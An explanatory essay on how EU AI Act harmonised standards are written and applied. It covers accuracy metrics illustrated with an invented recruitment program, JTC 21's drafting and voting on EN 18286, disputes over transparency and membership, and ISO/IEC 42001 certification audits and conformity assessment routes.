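A recruitment program, a tumour detector and a power-grid controller all need to be accurate, but no single accuracy figure would suit all three. The new accuracy draft is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry, describes the earlier joint draft on accuracy and robustness as setting out "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular applications.

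Even for one use, different metrics can favour different systems. In its request, the Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which commonly means the share of decisions that are right. The invented figures below show why. A panel considers 500 of 2,000 applicants suitable, and the provider can run its program in a lenient or a strict setting. Recall is the share of suitable applicants the program forwards, and precision is the share of forwarded applicants who are suitable.

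| Setting | Suitable applicants forwarded | Unsuitable applicants forwarded | Recall | Precision | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 450 | 450 | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Strict | 350 | 100 | 70% | 78% | 87.5% |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% | None to measure | 75% |

A program that rejects everyone makes as many correct decisions as the lenient setting, because most applicants are unsuitable. An employer with little time might prefer the strict setting, while a suitable applicant would prefer the lenient one. A committee that set a minimum for precision alone would push providers to reject more of the suitable applicants.

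These are good reasons to let the provider choose, since it knows how the system will be used and can explain the trade-off to its customers. A fixed figure might also be out of date within a year, and companies that had reached it would have little reason to go further. The case is stronger still for robustness and cybersecurity, because attacks change. CEN's cybersecurity draft covers measures against attempts to manipulate a system's training, and meeting a pass mark based on last year's attacks would be little evidence that a system can resist new ones.

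Using harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights also raises a question of legitimacy. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* criticises this use because EU law intends the standards to remain technical and free of political judgment. For example, how many suitable people a recruitment program may reject is partly a political question, and a committee of engineers and company representatives has no mandate to answer it.

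That argument has merit, but if the committee doesn't choose, the provider will, and it has even less of a mandate and a stake in the answer. It can declare a figure it knows it will beat, or pick the metric on which its product looks best. An employer comparing one supplier's 92% recall with another's 88% precision learns almost nothing about which program is better. Applicants, who are harmed by a low figure, have no part in the choice. Providers that set low targets would also get the same presumption of conformity as those that set high ones, provided that both followed the procedure.

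A committee can remove some of this freedom by fixing how providers measure, without setting a level. Car makers declare their own models' fuel consumption, but they all use the same test, so buyers can compare the results. ETUC's newsletter describes a similar project, ISO/IEC 23282, which covers metrics for natural language processing systems and includes requirements on how to apply them. A standard for recruitment software could require every provider to report recall and precision on applications from a common pool. The committee could add a minimum once it had seen what good products achieve, preferably after legislators had decided how much error they would tolerate. Until then, a poor product could still comply, but its provider would have to publish the low scores.

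### One test and three verdicts

Even after a provider has declared a metric and a level, the clause has to state how a test result counts against them. In this invented example, a provider declares 92% recall for its recruitment program. A laboratory takes 500 new applications that a panel considered suitable, and the program forwards 450 of them. (This measures agreement with the panel, which may not be the same as finding the best employees.)

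The measured recall, or point estimate, is 450 ÷ 500 = 90%. With another 500 applications the result would have been slightly different, so the laboratory also calculates a 95% confidence interval, by a method that captures the true recall in about 95% of repeated tests. A common formula, the Wilson interval, gives 87.1% to 92.3%. Three reasonable clauses lead to these results:

| Wording of the clause | Verdict | Fewest applicants out of 500 for a pass |
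|---|---|---|
| The measured recall shall be at least the declared value | Fail, because 90% is below 92% | 460 |
| The 95% interval shall not lie entirely below the declared value | Pass, because the interval extends to 92.3% | 449 |
| The lower bound of the 95% interval shall be at least the declared value | Fail, because 87.1% is below 92% | 472 |

Two competent auditors with the same evidence could therefore disagree if the clause said only that the system "shall achieve the declared recall". The committee has to choose a more specific wording, and the choice affects how often a program is wrongly failed or wrongly passed. A program with a true recall of exactly 92% would pass the point-estimate clause slightly more than half the time, the interval clause about 97% of the time, and the lower-bound clause about one time in forty. The interval clause would therefore rarely fail a provider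 that had declared its recall accurately, but a program with a true recall of 88% would also pass it in about one test in eight.

The result also depends on the size of the test. If the laboratory had tested only 50 applications and the program had forwarded 45, the interval would run from about 79% to 96%, and a provider could have declared 95% and passed the interval clause. If the program had forwarded 4,500 out of 5,000, the interval would run from about 89.1% to 90.8%, and a declaration of 92% would fail. Providers therefore benefit from small tests under the interval clause, unless the committee also sets a minimum number of cases. Under the lower-bound clause, they benefit from large tests, which is better for applicants but expensive for a firm of twelve people.

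A provider that may choose its own level can always satisfy the lower-bound clause by declaring a lower one. If it declared a recall of 87%, the same program would pass the same test under all three wordings. This is acceptable if customers read the declaration, because they would see a figure that the evidence supports. The clause limits how far a provider can overstate performance, but the quality of the program still depends on what customers will accept or the law requires.

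The average can also hide which applicants the program serves worst. Suppose 40 of the 500 suitable applicants had taken a career break to care for a relative, and the program forwarded 30 of them, along with 420 of the other 460. Recall is then 75% for the carers and about 91% for everyone else. With only 40 carers, the interval for their recall is wide, from about 60% to 86%, but all of it lies below the overall result of 90%. A clause on overall recall would not reveal this difference, however carefully the committee worded its statistics. To reveal it, the committee would have to require separate results for named groups and enough applications from each.

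## Getting a text agreed: committees, votes and disputes

A committee can word a clause on recall in several reasonable ways, and the wording it chooses determines which programs pass. In JTC 21, working groups of experts make these choices by consensus. Consensus in standards work means that no important party keeps up a serious objection. The national standards bodies then vote on the result. EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first AI Act text to complete the procedure, and it took almost three and a half years.

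### EN 18286 from request to citation

JTC 21 has five working groups, which deal with strategy, operational matters, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, chairs the group on operational matters, which wrote EN 18286.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
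| October 2024 | The project for a European quality management standard wins approval |
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on a draft |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry opens |
| 22 January 2026 | The public enquiry closes |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

The project started late. Smith dates its approval to October 2024, seventeen months after the Commission's request, probably in part because ISO/IEC 42001 seemed to meet the need until May 2024. Drafting then went fairly quickly, and ETUC reports that the working group agreed on the draft unanimously a year after the approval. That is impressive for a committee that includes companies, trade unions and consumer organisations, though unanimity is easier to reach on a text that lets providers set their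 own test limits and only recommends consulting the people affected.

In a public enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment on the draft through the national standards body, even if they aren't a member of it. The national bodies also vote on whether they support the draft. The enquiry on EN 18286 lasted twelve weeks. Normally, after an enquiry, the committee works through the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.

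Members in 34 countries must then adopt the standard, unaltered, as a national standard. Estonia's edition, for example, has been valid since 3 August, according to its standards body, EVS (2026). Seven of the 34 countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, are outside the EU, so a text written to support an EU law becomes a national standard there too.

The citation took another three months. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. All the AI Act standards had been due in April 2025, so even the fastest was about eighteen months late.

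### The vote that a draft may skip

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a further decision the boards made between 14 and 16 October. If the enquiry on a draft ends positively, CEN and CENELEC may publish it without a formal vote. The boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

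Skipping the final vote saves the weeks of voting and the time needed to resolve comments from the enquiry, which the committee leaves for the next version of the standard. Suppose an association of carers reads a draft and points out that a provider could leave career breaks out of its bias tests. Under the normal procedure, the committee has to address the comment, and a national body that dislikes the answer can still vote against the final text. If the vote is skipped, the standard is published with the gap. If the Commission then cites the standard, providers that leave career breaks out of their tests have a presumption of conformity until the next version arrives.

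ETUC reports that some experts in the working groups objected to the decisions, and that the chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. Choosing drafters from experts who are already active is also open to criticism. Those experts tend to be the ones whose employers pay for their time, so the drafting group may be less varied than the committee around it.

The boards also had a reasonable case. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that, at a session in late 2025, the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards. Newcomers would have needed months to learn the drafts. The small group's texts still go back to the working groups for final comments and then to a public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC calls the whole package of measures exceptional and temporary.

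The Commission confirmed at JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry as well as at the end. This safeguard should catch conflicts with the Act while they are still easy to correct. It offers little help to the carers' association, which sees the draft only after the Commission's check.

EN 18286 almost certainly went through the formal vote. CEN's catalogue entry shows that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, and the consumer organisation ANEC also dates the approval to June. The text also changed after the enquiry. The published scope has a new sentence about high-risk systems and no longer mentions "improvement" of the quality management system. If the draft had skipped the vote, changes prompted by comments would have waited for a second edition.

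The measures have not produced the standards on time. In December 2025 ETUC expected a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to go to enquiry on 23 January 2026. A narrower draft, on logging alone, went out on 28 May. The risk management standard followed a similar course, and the accuracy standard has not yet reached enquiry. CEN and CENELEC may still use the shortcut for these standards. The argument about it will matter more than it did for EN 18286, because these standards deal with the AI systems themselves.

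### International texts or European ones

Companies that sell in many countries would rather follow one standard than several. Adopting an international text also saves the committee from drafting its own from scratch, and CEN's agreement with ISO favours adoption where the text fits. The European Commission accepts part of this argument. It wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that some international standards may suit European needs, partly because European experts played a strong part in writing them with EU law in mind.

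One argument for European texts is that SC 42 writes for countries that have no law like the Act. The national bodies of the United States and China, which also vote in SC 42, have no particular reason to care whether a clause satisfies Article 17. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that investigates corporate lobbying, adds that small firms, academics and civil society are less well represented in ISO than in Europe. An international text can therefore bring into EU law decisions that these groups had little chance to influence.

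After the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, JTC 21 wrote EN 18286. It also proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 directly and put it out for comment from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. For two months, national bodies were taking comments on both standards at once. If the members adopt ISO/IEC 42001, it will carry the prefix "EN" and look much like EN 18286 to a hurried buyer, but following it will bring no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

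For logging, the committee has divided the work more usefully. ISO and the IEC lead on ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common logging capabilities and a model of the information in a log. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers what the Act requires. Suppliers inside and outside Europe can use the same log format, and only those selling in the EU need the additional clauses. This arrangement works best where the international text is descriptive and the European one imposes duties. The two sides can share less on management systems and risk because they disagree about the aim.

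### How much detail to write down

The European Commission reviewed all the draft AI Act standards in February 2025, and one of its main concerns was the "level of granularity of technical requirements". The Commission did not specify in its reply to the Ombudsman whether the drafts had too much detail or too little. Too little is more likely, since its request for the standards asked for objectively verifiable criteria.

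Auditors want detail. Small suppliers often do too, because a firm of twelve people can follow a test procedure more easily than it can work out what "appropriate metrics" are and defend its choice. The breadth of the standards and the speed of technical change are arguments against detail, as they are against fixed figures. Detail can also favour particular companies. If a clause prescribes the test that one large supplier already runs, only its competitors have to change their procedures.

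The draft on risk management shows how hard the bargaining can be. By December 2025 the working group was finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" (requests to look at a point again). It had started with the definitions and the requirements for the risk management system, then moved on to the process itself. To finish sooner, the group set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks for a separate project planned for 2026.

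Postponing the catalogue of common problems was a sensible way to save time, but it affects suppliers unequally. A large company with its own specialists can probably follow a risk management process without the catalogue. A small recruitment firm that has never thought about career breaks would benefit most from having it.

The Commission also reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025 and identified improvements the draft needed before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team responded with what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise" and hoped to finish it before Christmas.

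At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The committee's plenary drew about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, but attending a meeting is much less work than writing a clause, and the newsletter that reported the attendance also included a request for more contributions to the draft on datasets. A working group can agree in an afternoon that a provider "shall define suitable metrics", but to specify a test that two laboratories can reproduce, it needs someone who has run such tests and whose employer will spare them for several weeks. Some of the vagueness in the drafts may therefore be due to a shortage of such people rather than to disagreement.

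The Commission leaves the missing clauses to the experts. It says it may not interfere with the substance if the text follows EU law and covers the legal requirements. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

### Engineers and fundamental rights

Unlike a committee writing standards for crash helmets, JTC 21 has to decide when an intrusion on privacy is proportionate, or at least write the procedure by which a provider decides. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" to interpret what fundamental rights require.

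The Commission's answer is mainly about expertise. It says it knew the subject was new for product standards and asked CEN and CENELEC to bring in people who understand fundamental rights. It says many more of them then took part than in other fields. They include experts from ANEC, ETUC, the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. ANEC has also published a checklist that commenters can use to judge whether an AI standard protects people's rights, similar to the one the Commission uses for its own assessment.

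But expertise does not give a committee a political mandate. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry, the European Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

Defenders of the arrangement can point to democratic controls before and after a standard is written. Parliament and the member states adopted the Act knowing that standards would supply the detail, and they can object to a harmonised standard after the Commission has cited it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. They can object only on the ground that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements, so this control is much weaker against a permissible but unpopular choice than against a misreading of the law. Members of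 Parliament who thought a limit of fifteen places too generous to the provider, for example, would have to show that the Act rules it out, which is hard when the Act contains no figure.

### Two counts of one committee

If the committee makes political choices, its membership matters. Corporate Europe Observatory and JTC 21 itself each counted the members in early 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

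| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Who did the counting | An outside campaign organisation | The committee's own task group on inclusiveness, led by ETUC |
| People covered | 143 participants whom it identified | Participants who answered, out of 195 eligible |
| Source of the affiliations | Its own research | The participants' answers |
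| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

According to Euronews (2025), the 55% consisted of 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies. At least 13 worked for Microsoft, IBM, Amazon or Google. The Commission first responded in January 2025, acknowledging that industry was still in the majority, though it had no official figures. By February 2026 it was citing the survey instead.

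Both results could be correct. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory had missed at least 57 of them. With exactly 200 experts, business would be in the minority if no more than 21 of those 57 came from companies or consultancies. Experts are hard to classify when their employers are hard to identify, and the missing experts may well differ from the rest.

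How consultants were classified could explain the difference even without the missing members. Corporate Europe Observatory reasonably counted them with business because they may be working for corporate clients, but a self-employed consultant filling in the survey might just as reasonably tick "independent". Moving the 24 consultants out of the business group would reduce the group's share of the 143 from 55% to 38% and reverse the finding.

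The survey's sample may be biased, because people who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire from a task group on the subject, and people from civil society probably care more than most. A low response rate would make this a serious problem.

Outsiders cannot repeat either count, so neither figure meets the committee's own test for a good clause, which is that it be objectively verifiable. The committee's online platform shows which national body nominated each expert, but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also asks participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use what they have heard. The simplest remedy would be to publish a list of members, their employers and, for consultants, their clients in the field.

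Headcounts also don't show differences in influence. Small Business Standards chairs the group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, which gives it a stronger position than its one seat suggests. But a large company can pay several people to follow every draft. The EU gives a combined average of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation, and this has to fund their work on everything from toys to steel. ETUC's share is €366,000. The environmental organisation, ECOS, appears to follow the AI work without participating actively in the technical discussions.

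The European Commission defends a strong role for industry because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. That is fair, since a committee without developers would write poor clauses, but it does not justify keeping the participants' names private.

### Two rulings and a complaint

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union turned this complaint about conduct into a legal one. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a contractor blamed the crushed stone beneath a Dublin building for cracks in its floors and ceilings, and sued the supplier. The Irish courts needed to know what a harmonised standard for such stone meant. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, although a private body had written it, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's supervision, including its duty to subject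 the drafting to "detailed monitoring".

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their texts. The Court ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed those interests. EN 18286 has been a cited standard since October 2026, so anyone who asks the Commission for a copy should now be able to rely on this ruling.

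Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that a process that produces law should be open while it is under way. It asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including published affiliations, minutes and working documents, declarations of interest by consultants, and a balanced membership.

In January 2025, the Commission had told the organisation that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it". The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September and remarked that this position was hard to reconcile with the case law. In February 2026, the Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete and accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting.

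The European Commission conceded much less on openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that publishing these would harm the standards bodies commercially. It rejected the rules for expert groups because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

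This last argument answers only the most extreme version of the request. A committee could require its members to declare their interests without excluding anyone or expecting a Microsoft employee to be neutral about Microsoft. The point about timing has more legal force, but it means that the public gains a right to the text only when it is too late to change it. The public enquiry reduces this problem by letting people comment on a complete draft, but they still can't see which alternatives the committee rejected or who argued against them.

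The Court has not settled whether the Commission is right. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the judges had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about which legal instruments the Commission could use to demand more openness.

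The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 mostly favoured the Commission. She found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society participation. But she stressed that procedures for measures that play such a large part in applying EU law should be transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made her request public. The membership list and the minutes remain closed for now. The Ombudsman cannot compel anyone to follow her suggestions, and the Commission can only press CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies with their own rules.

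### What the delay changed

The late standards helped delay the law's rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of those rules to the availability of standards and other support. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026, moved the deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover from August 2027 to August 2028.

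JTC 21 was not the only cause. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union also cite member states' delays in setting up supervision and conformity assessment. But a provider can't prepare well for an audit against a standard that does not exist, and many companies would have had to guess at the requirements or wait for the standard.

The postponement gives the supplier of the recruitment program sixteen more months before it must meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, logging and human oversight. Discrimination law still protects the applicant who spent two years looking after her father, but she may need those logs to prove her case.

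Linking the deadline to the standards would also have given companies in JTC 21 an incentive to stall, since they could have delayed their own obligations by drafting slowly or submitting many more reconsideration requests. There is no evidence that any company has done so, and the shortage of expertise is enough to explain the delays. A date set in the law is still safer, because nobody has to wonder whether companies are stalling to postpone their obligations.

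### Other ways to get a text

If the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards, the Act allows the Commission to write and adopt common specifications, which bring the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Common specifications would have a clearer public mandate than a committee's text, but writing them would require the technical experts whom the Commission says are in short supply.

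In 2025 the Commission began a broader reform by calling for evidence on revising Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standardisation. ETUC (2025) said the process would take about twelve months and end in a proposal, which the Commission put forward in October 2026. The regulation sets out how the Commission requests standards, what the standards bodies must publish and how they must involve smaller interests, so most of the disputes in JTC 21 concern matters it covers. A revised version could, for instance, require the bodies to publish their experts' affiliations, which would give the Commission the instrument that the Ombudsman asked about. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the reform, and that will probably take too long to help with most of the current AI drafts.

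In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began piloting a different way to start work on AI standards, using "zero drafts". NIST collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text and passes it to a standards body, which can change it and takes it through the usual procedure. Early topics include documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems.

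A zero draft lets people contribute without joining a committee or travelling to Copenhagen for four days. It also helps with the shortage of writers, because a committee can usually criticise a text faster than it can write one. But the first author has a lot of influence over what later readers argue about, and a government agency may have its own priorities. If the agency published the comments it received, people could see whose ideas it used.

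EN 18286 took about a year to go from project approval to an agreed draft, and another year from there to citation. A good zero draft could have shortened the first year, but the enquiry, the vote and the Commission's assessment would have taken as long as before. A zero draft would be more useful for the accuracy standard, on which the committee has the most technical work left. NIST or anyone else could include a minimum recall for recruitment software and a reproducible test for it, but the national bodies would still have to agree on the number.

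## Checking conformity: from clause to evidence to certificate

Once a committee has agreed on a text, somebody has to check whether a company follows it. The supplier of the recruitment program can check itself, which is cheap but convinces few people. An employer that wants to buy the program can send its own staff to audit the supplier and ask exactly what it needs to know, but a supplier with 300 customers can hardly host 300 audits. The supplier can instead pay an independent certification body to audit it once, then show every customer the certificate. The clauses can be the same in all three cases, but different people apply them, and they stand to lose different things by reporting an unwelcome result.

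### Who checks the certifier

An employer that relies on a certificate has to trust the certifier, so accreditation bodies examine whether certifiers are competent and impartial. In March, for example, BSI (2026) announced that ANAB, a US accreditation body, had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. BSI already had accreditation from the British and Dutch bodies.

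Accreditation bodies work from standards too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifying management systems of any kind, from quality to information security. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, July 2025) adds rules for certifying AI management systems. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements for certifiers.

India's accreditation board, NABCB, has turned both sets of rules into a form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Beside each clause, the certifier writes where its own procedures address it, and the board's assessors mark "Yes" or "No" and add comments. This part of accreditation checks paperwork, but accreditation staff can also sit in on a certifier's audits, which is a better test of whether its auditors notice problems.

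A certifier does not need accreditation to sell certificates for a voluntary standard, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate as well as the certifier's.

### What an AI auditor has to know

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree, at least four years of full-time work in data protection or IT, and at least one year "related to AI systems". The auditor must also have completed at least 24 hours of relevant training and, within the last five years, have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or done at least three such audits. Most of these requirements also apply to the people who review audit reports and hear appeals.

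Even this clause can be read in two ways. A candidate with four years in IT, including one on an AI project, meets it if the AI year can count toward the four, but not if it must be additional. "Related to AI" is also broad enough to include a year spent buying chatbots.

Each member of the audit team must understand the basic concepts of AI, the client's business and ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Knowledge of machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment can be spread across the team. Together, the auditors must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. At the recruitment supplier, for example, they might trace a complaint from a rejected carer back to a risk assessment that did not cover career breaks.

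ISO/IEC 42006 also governs how long the audit takes. The calculation starts with the number of people involved in the client's AI work, with part-timers and contractors converted into full-time equivalents. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives some of the figures.

| People involved in AI | Days: producer of AI systems | Days: developer, provider or user | Days: client with several roles |
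|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A producer is responsible for the whole life cycle of a product that uses AI, so an audit of a recruitment supplier with twelve people would start at six days, or half a day per person. An audit of a producer with 150 people would start at 13 days, or less than a tenth of a day per person. Less time per person is reasonable for checking a document such as an AI policy, which takes about as long to read in either firm, but the larger firm may have many more systems to examine.

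Headcount is also a poor guide to harm, since twelve people can screen 40,000 applicants or four million. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to consider the risks of a client's products, and the final draft from ISO/IEC includes a section on adjusting the starting figure. Two certifiers could still disagree about the total because, according to NABCB's form, the general rules exclude time spent by technical experts who are not auditors, while ISO/IEC 42006 relates its figures to the activities of the audit team "and potential technical experts on site".

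### An audit of the recruitment supplier

The supplier and certifier first agree on the scope. The supplier might prefer to certify only the team that runs its customer-support chatbot, then mention the certificate in advertisements for the recruitment program. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system and matches the statement of applicability, the supplier's list of necessary controls. The rules on advertising also forbid the supplier from implying that its certificate covers anything outside the scope.

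The client must tell the certifier before the audit which information it wants to withhold as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the system adequately without that information, the audit can't take place until the two sides agree on access.

Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to see how the supplier has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certifier, describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. The auditors point out anything that could count against the client later, and the client gets time to deal with it. For example, they might notice that the supplier's risk assessment predates its latest product.

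In stage 2, the auditors check whether the supplier does what it has documented. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. An auditor might ask a data scientist to describe the last time a test failed, then ask to see the record of that test. A member of staff usually accompanies each auditor as a guide. The guide is not allowed to influence the audit, but a data scientist might well choose her words more carefully if the guide is her manager.

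Auditors can't read every record in a few days, so they take samples. They have to tell the client at the closing meeting, and again in the report, that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain. A certificate seldom shows how large that uncertainty is.

When the auditors find that the supplier has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity, identify the clause and describe the evidence. They must not suggest a cause or a solution, because they would then be auditing their own advice the following year. They may note opportunities for improvement, but must not classify a nonconformity as one.

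ISO/IEC 17021-1 divides nonconformities into major ones, which affect the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor ones, which do not. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can together count as a major one. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only needs to accept the client's plan to correct it. If the certifier can't verify the corrections of major nonconformities within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

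Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and a full recertification audit before it expires. Surveillance audits cover part of the system, and always include complaints, changes and the correction of earlier failures. The certifier agrees the dates of ordinary visits with the client, but can arrive unannounced to investigate a complaint.

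The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The supplier may say that its management system is certified, but not that its recruitment program is.

### One clause, from wording to grade

Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 shows where checking conformity requires judgment. It requires an organisation to carry out AI risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur, and to keep records of the results. The following figures and findings are invented.

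The auditor asks for the supplier's procedure for deciding which changes are significant, a list of all releases in the past year, and the risk assessments. The supplier classed four of the 24 releases on the list as significant and has a dated assessment for each. If the auditor checked nothing else, the supplier would pass.

But the supplier's own engineers decided which releases were significant, so the auditor also samples six of the other 20. In one of the six, labelled "maintenance", the supplier replaced the language model it rents from another company. The new model ranks the same applications differently. The supplier's procedure counts any change that affects rankings as significant, but nobody assessed the risks of this one.

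The auditor had some luck, because if two of the 20 releases were wrongly classed, a random sample of six would miss both 48% of the time. A sample of 12 would miss both 15% of the time but take about twice as long to check. An experienced auditor would improve the odds by looking first at releases with large code changes or a cluster of complaints soon afterwards.

The finding is easy to defend because the supplier made a significant change without an assessment. The grade is harder to defend because the definition of "major" supports arguments for either grade. One auditor could call the nonconformity minor because the supplier assessed four changes properly and missed one. Another could call it major because a process that lets engineers avoid an assessment by choosing a label is unreliable, and the missed change affected every applicant.

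The clause is auditable, but the choice between a minor and a major finding may not be, and that choice matters a good deal to the supplier. After a minor finding, the supplier can receive its certificate once the certifier accepts a plan to correct the problem. After a major one, it must first carry out the missing assessment, change the procedure that let the release through, and satisfy the certifier that the new procedure works.

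Even a major finding would be about the missing assessment. The auditor has not tested whether the new model lowers the scores of people with career breaks, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require that test.

### Certifying a system: CertifAIEd

The IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme assesses individual AI products. It has separate sets of criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An IEEE-authorised assessor first works out which criteria matter for the product, given its use and the people it affects, then collects evidence that the product meets them. A certifier reviews the assessor's work before the product receives a mark. The IEEE also offers a certification for individuals who want to do these assessments.

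This fills a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves, since a buyer of the recruitment program would learn something about the program itself. The buyer would still need to know which criteria the assessor selected, because a mark for privacy is little help to an applicant who suspects bias.

An early pilot took place in Vienna with Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's utility company. A pilot with one willing public company can show that the procedure is workable. To test whether the criteria are auditable, the IEEE would have to give the same evidence to two teams of assessors working separately and compare their verdicts. This experiment would be cheap by the standards of the field.

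### Two routes under the AI Act

CertifAIEd and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale, but it usually lets providers do the assessment themselves.

In the procedure called internal control, the provider checks its own AI system. Annex VI, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, use its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and verify that the AI system's design and development process matches that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity.

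The other procedure involves an independent assessor, the notified body. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps the management system under surveillance. The notified body may also look at training and test data and, if the provider's evidence is not good enough, run its own tests.

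The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules on who uses which procedure.

| High-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometrics, where neither exists, or the provider has not applied the harmonised standard in full | Notified body |
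| Biometrics, where the Commission cited a standard with a restriction | Notified body, for the restricted part |
| Hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses | Internal control |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements |

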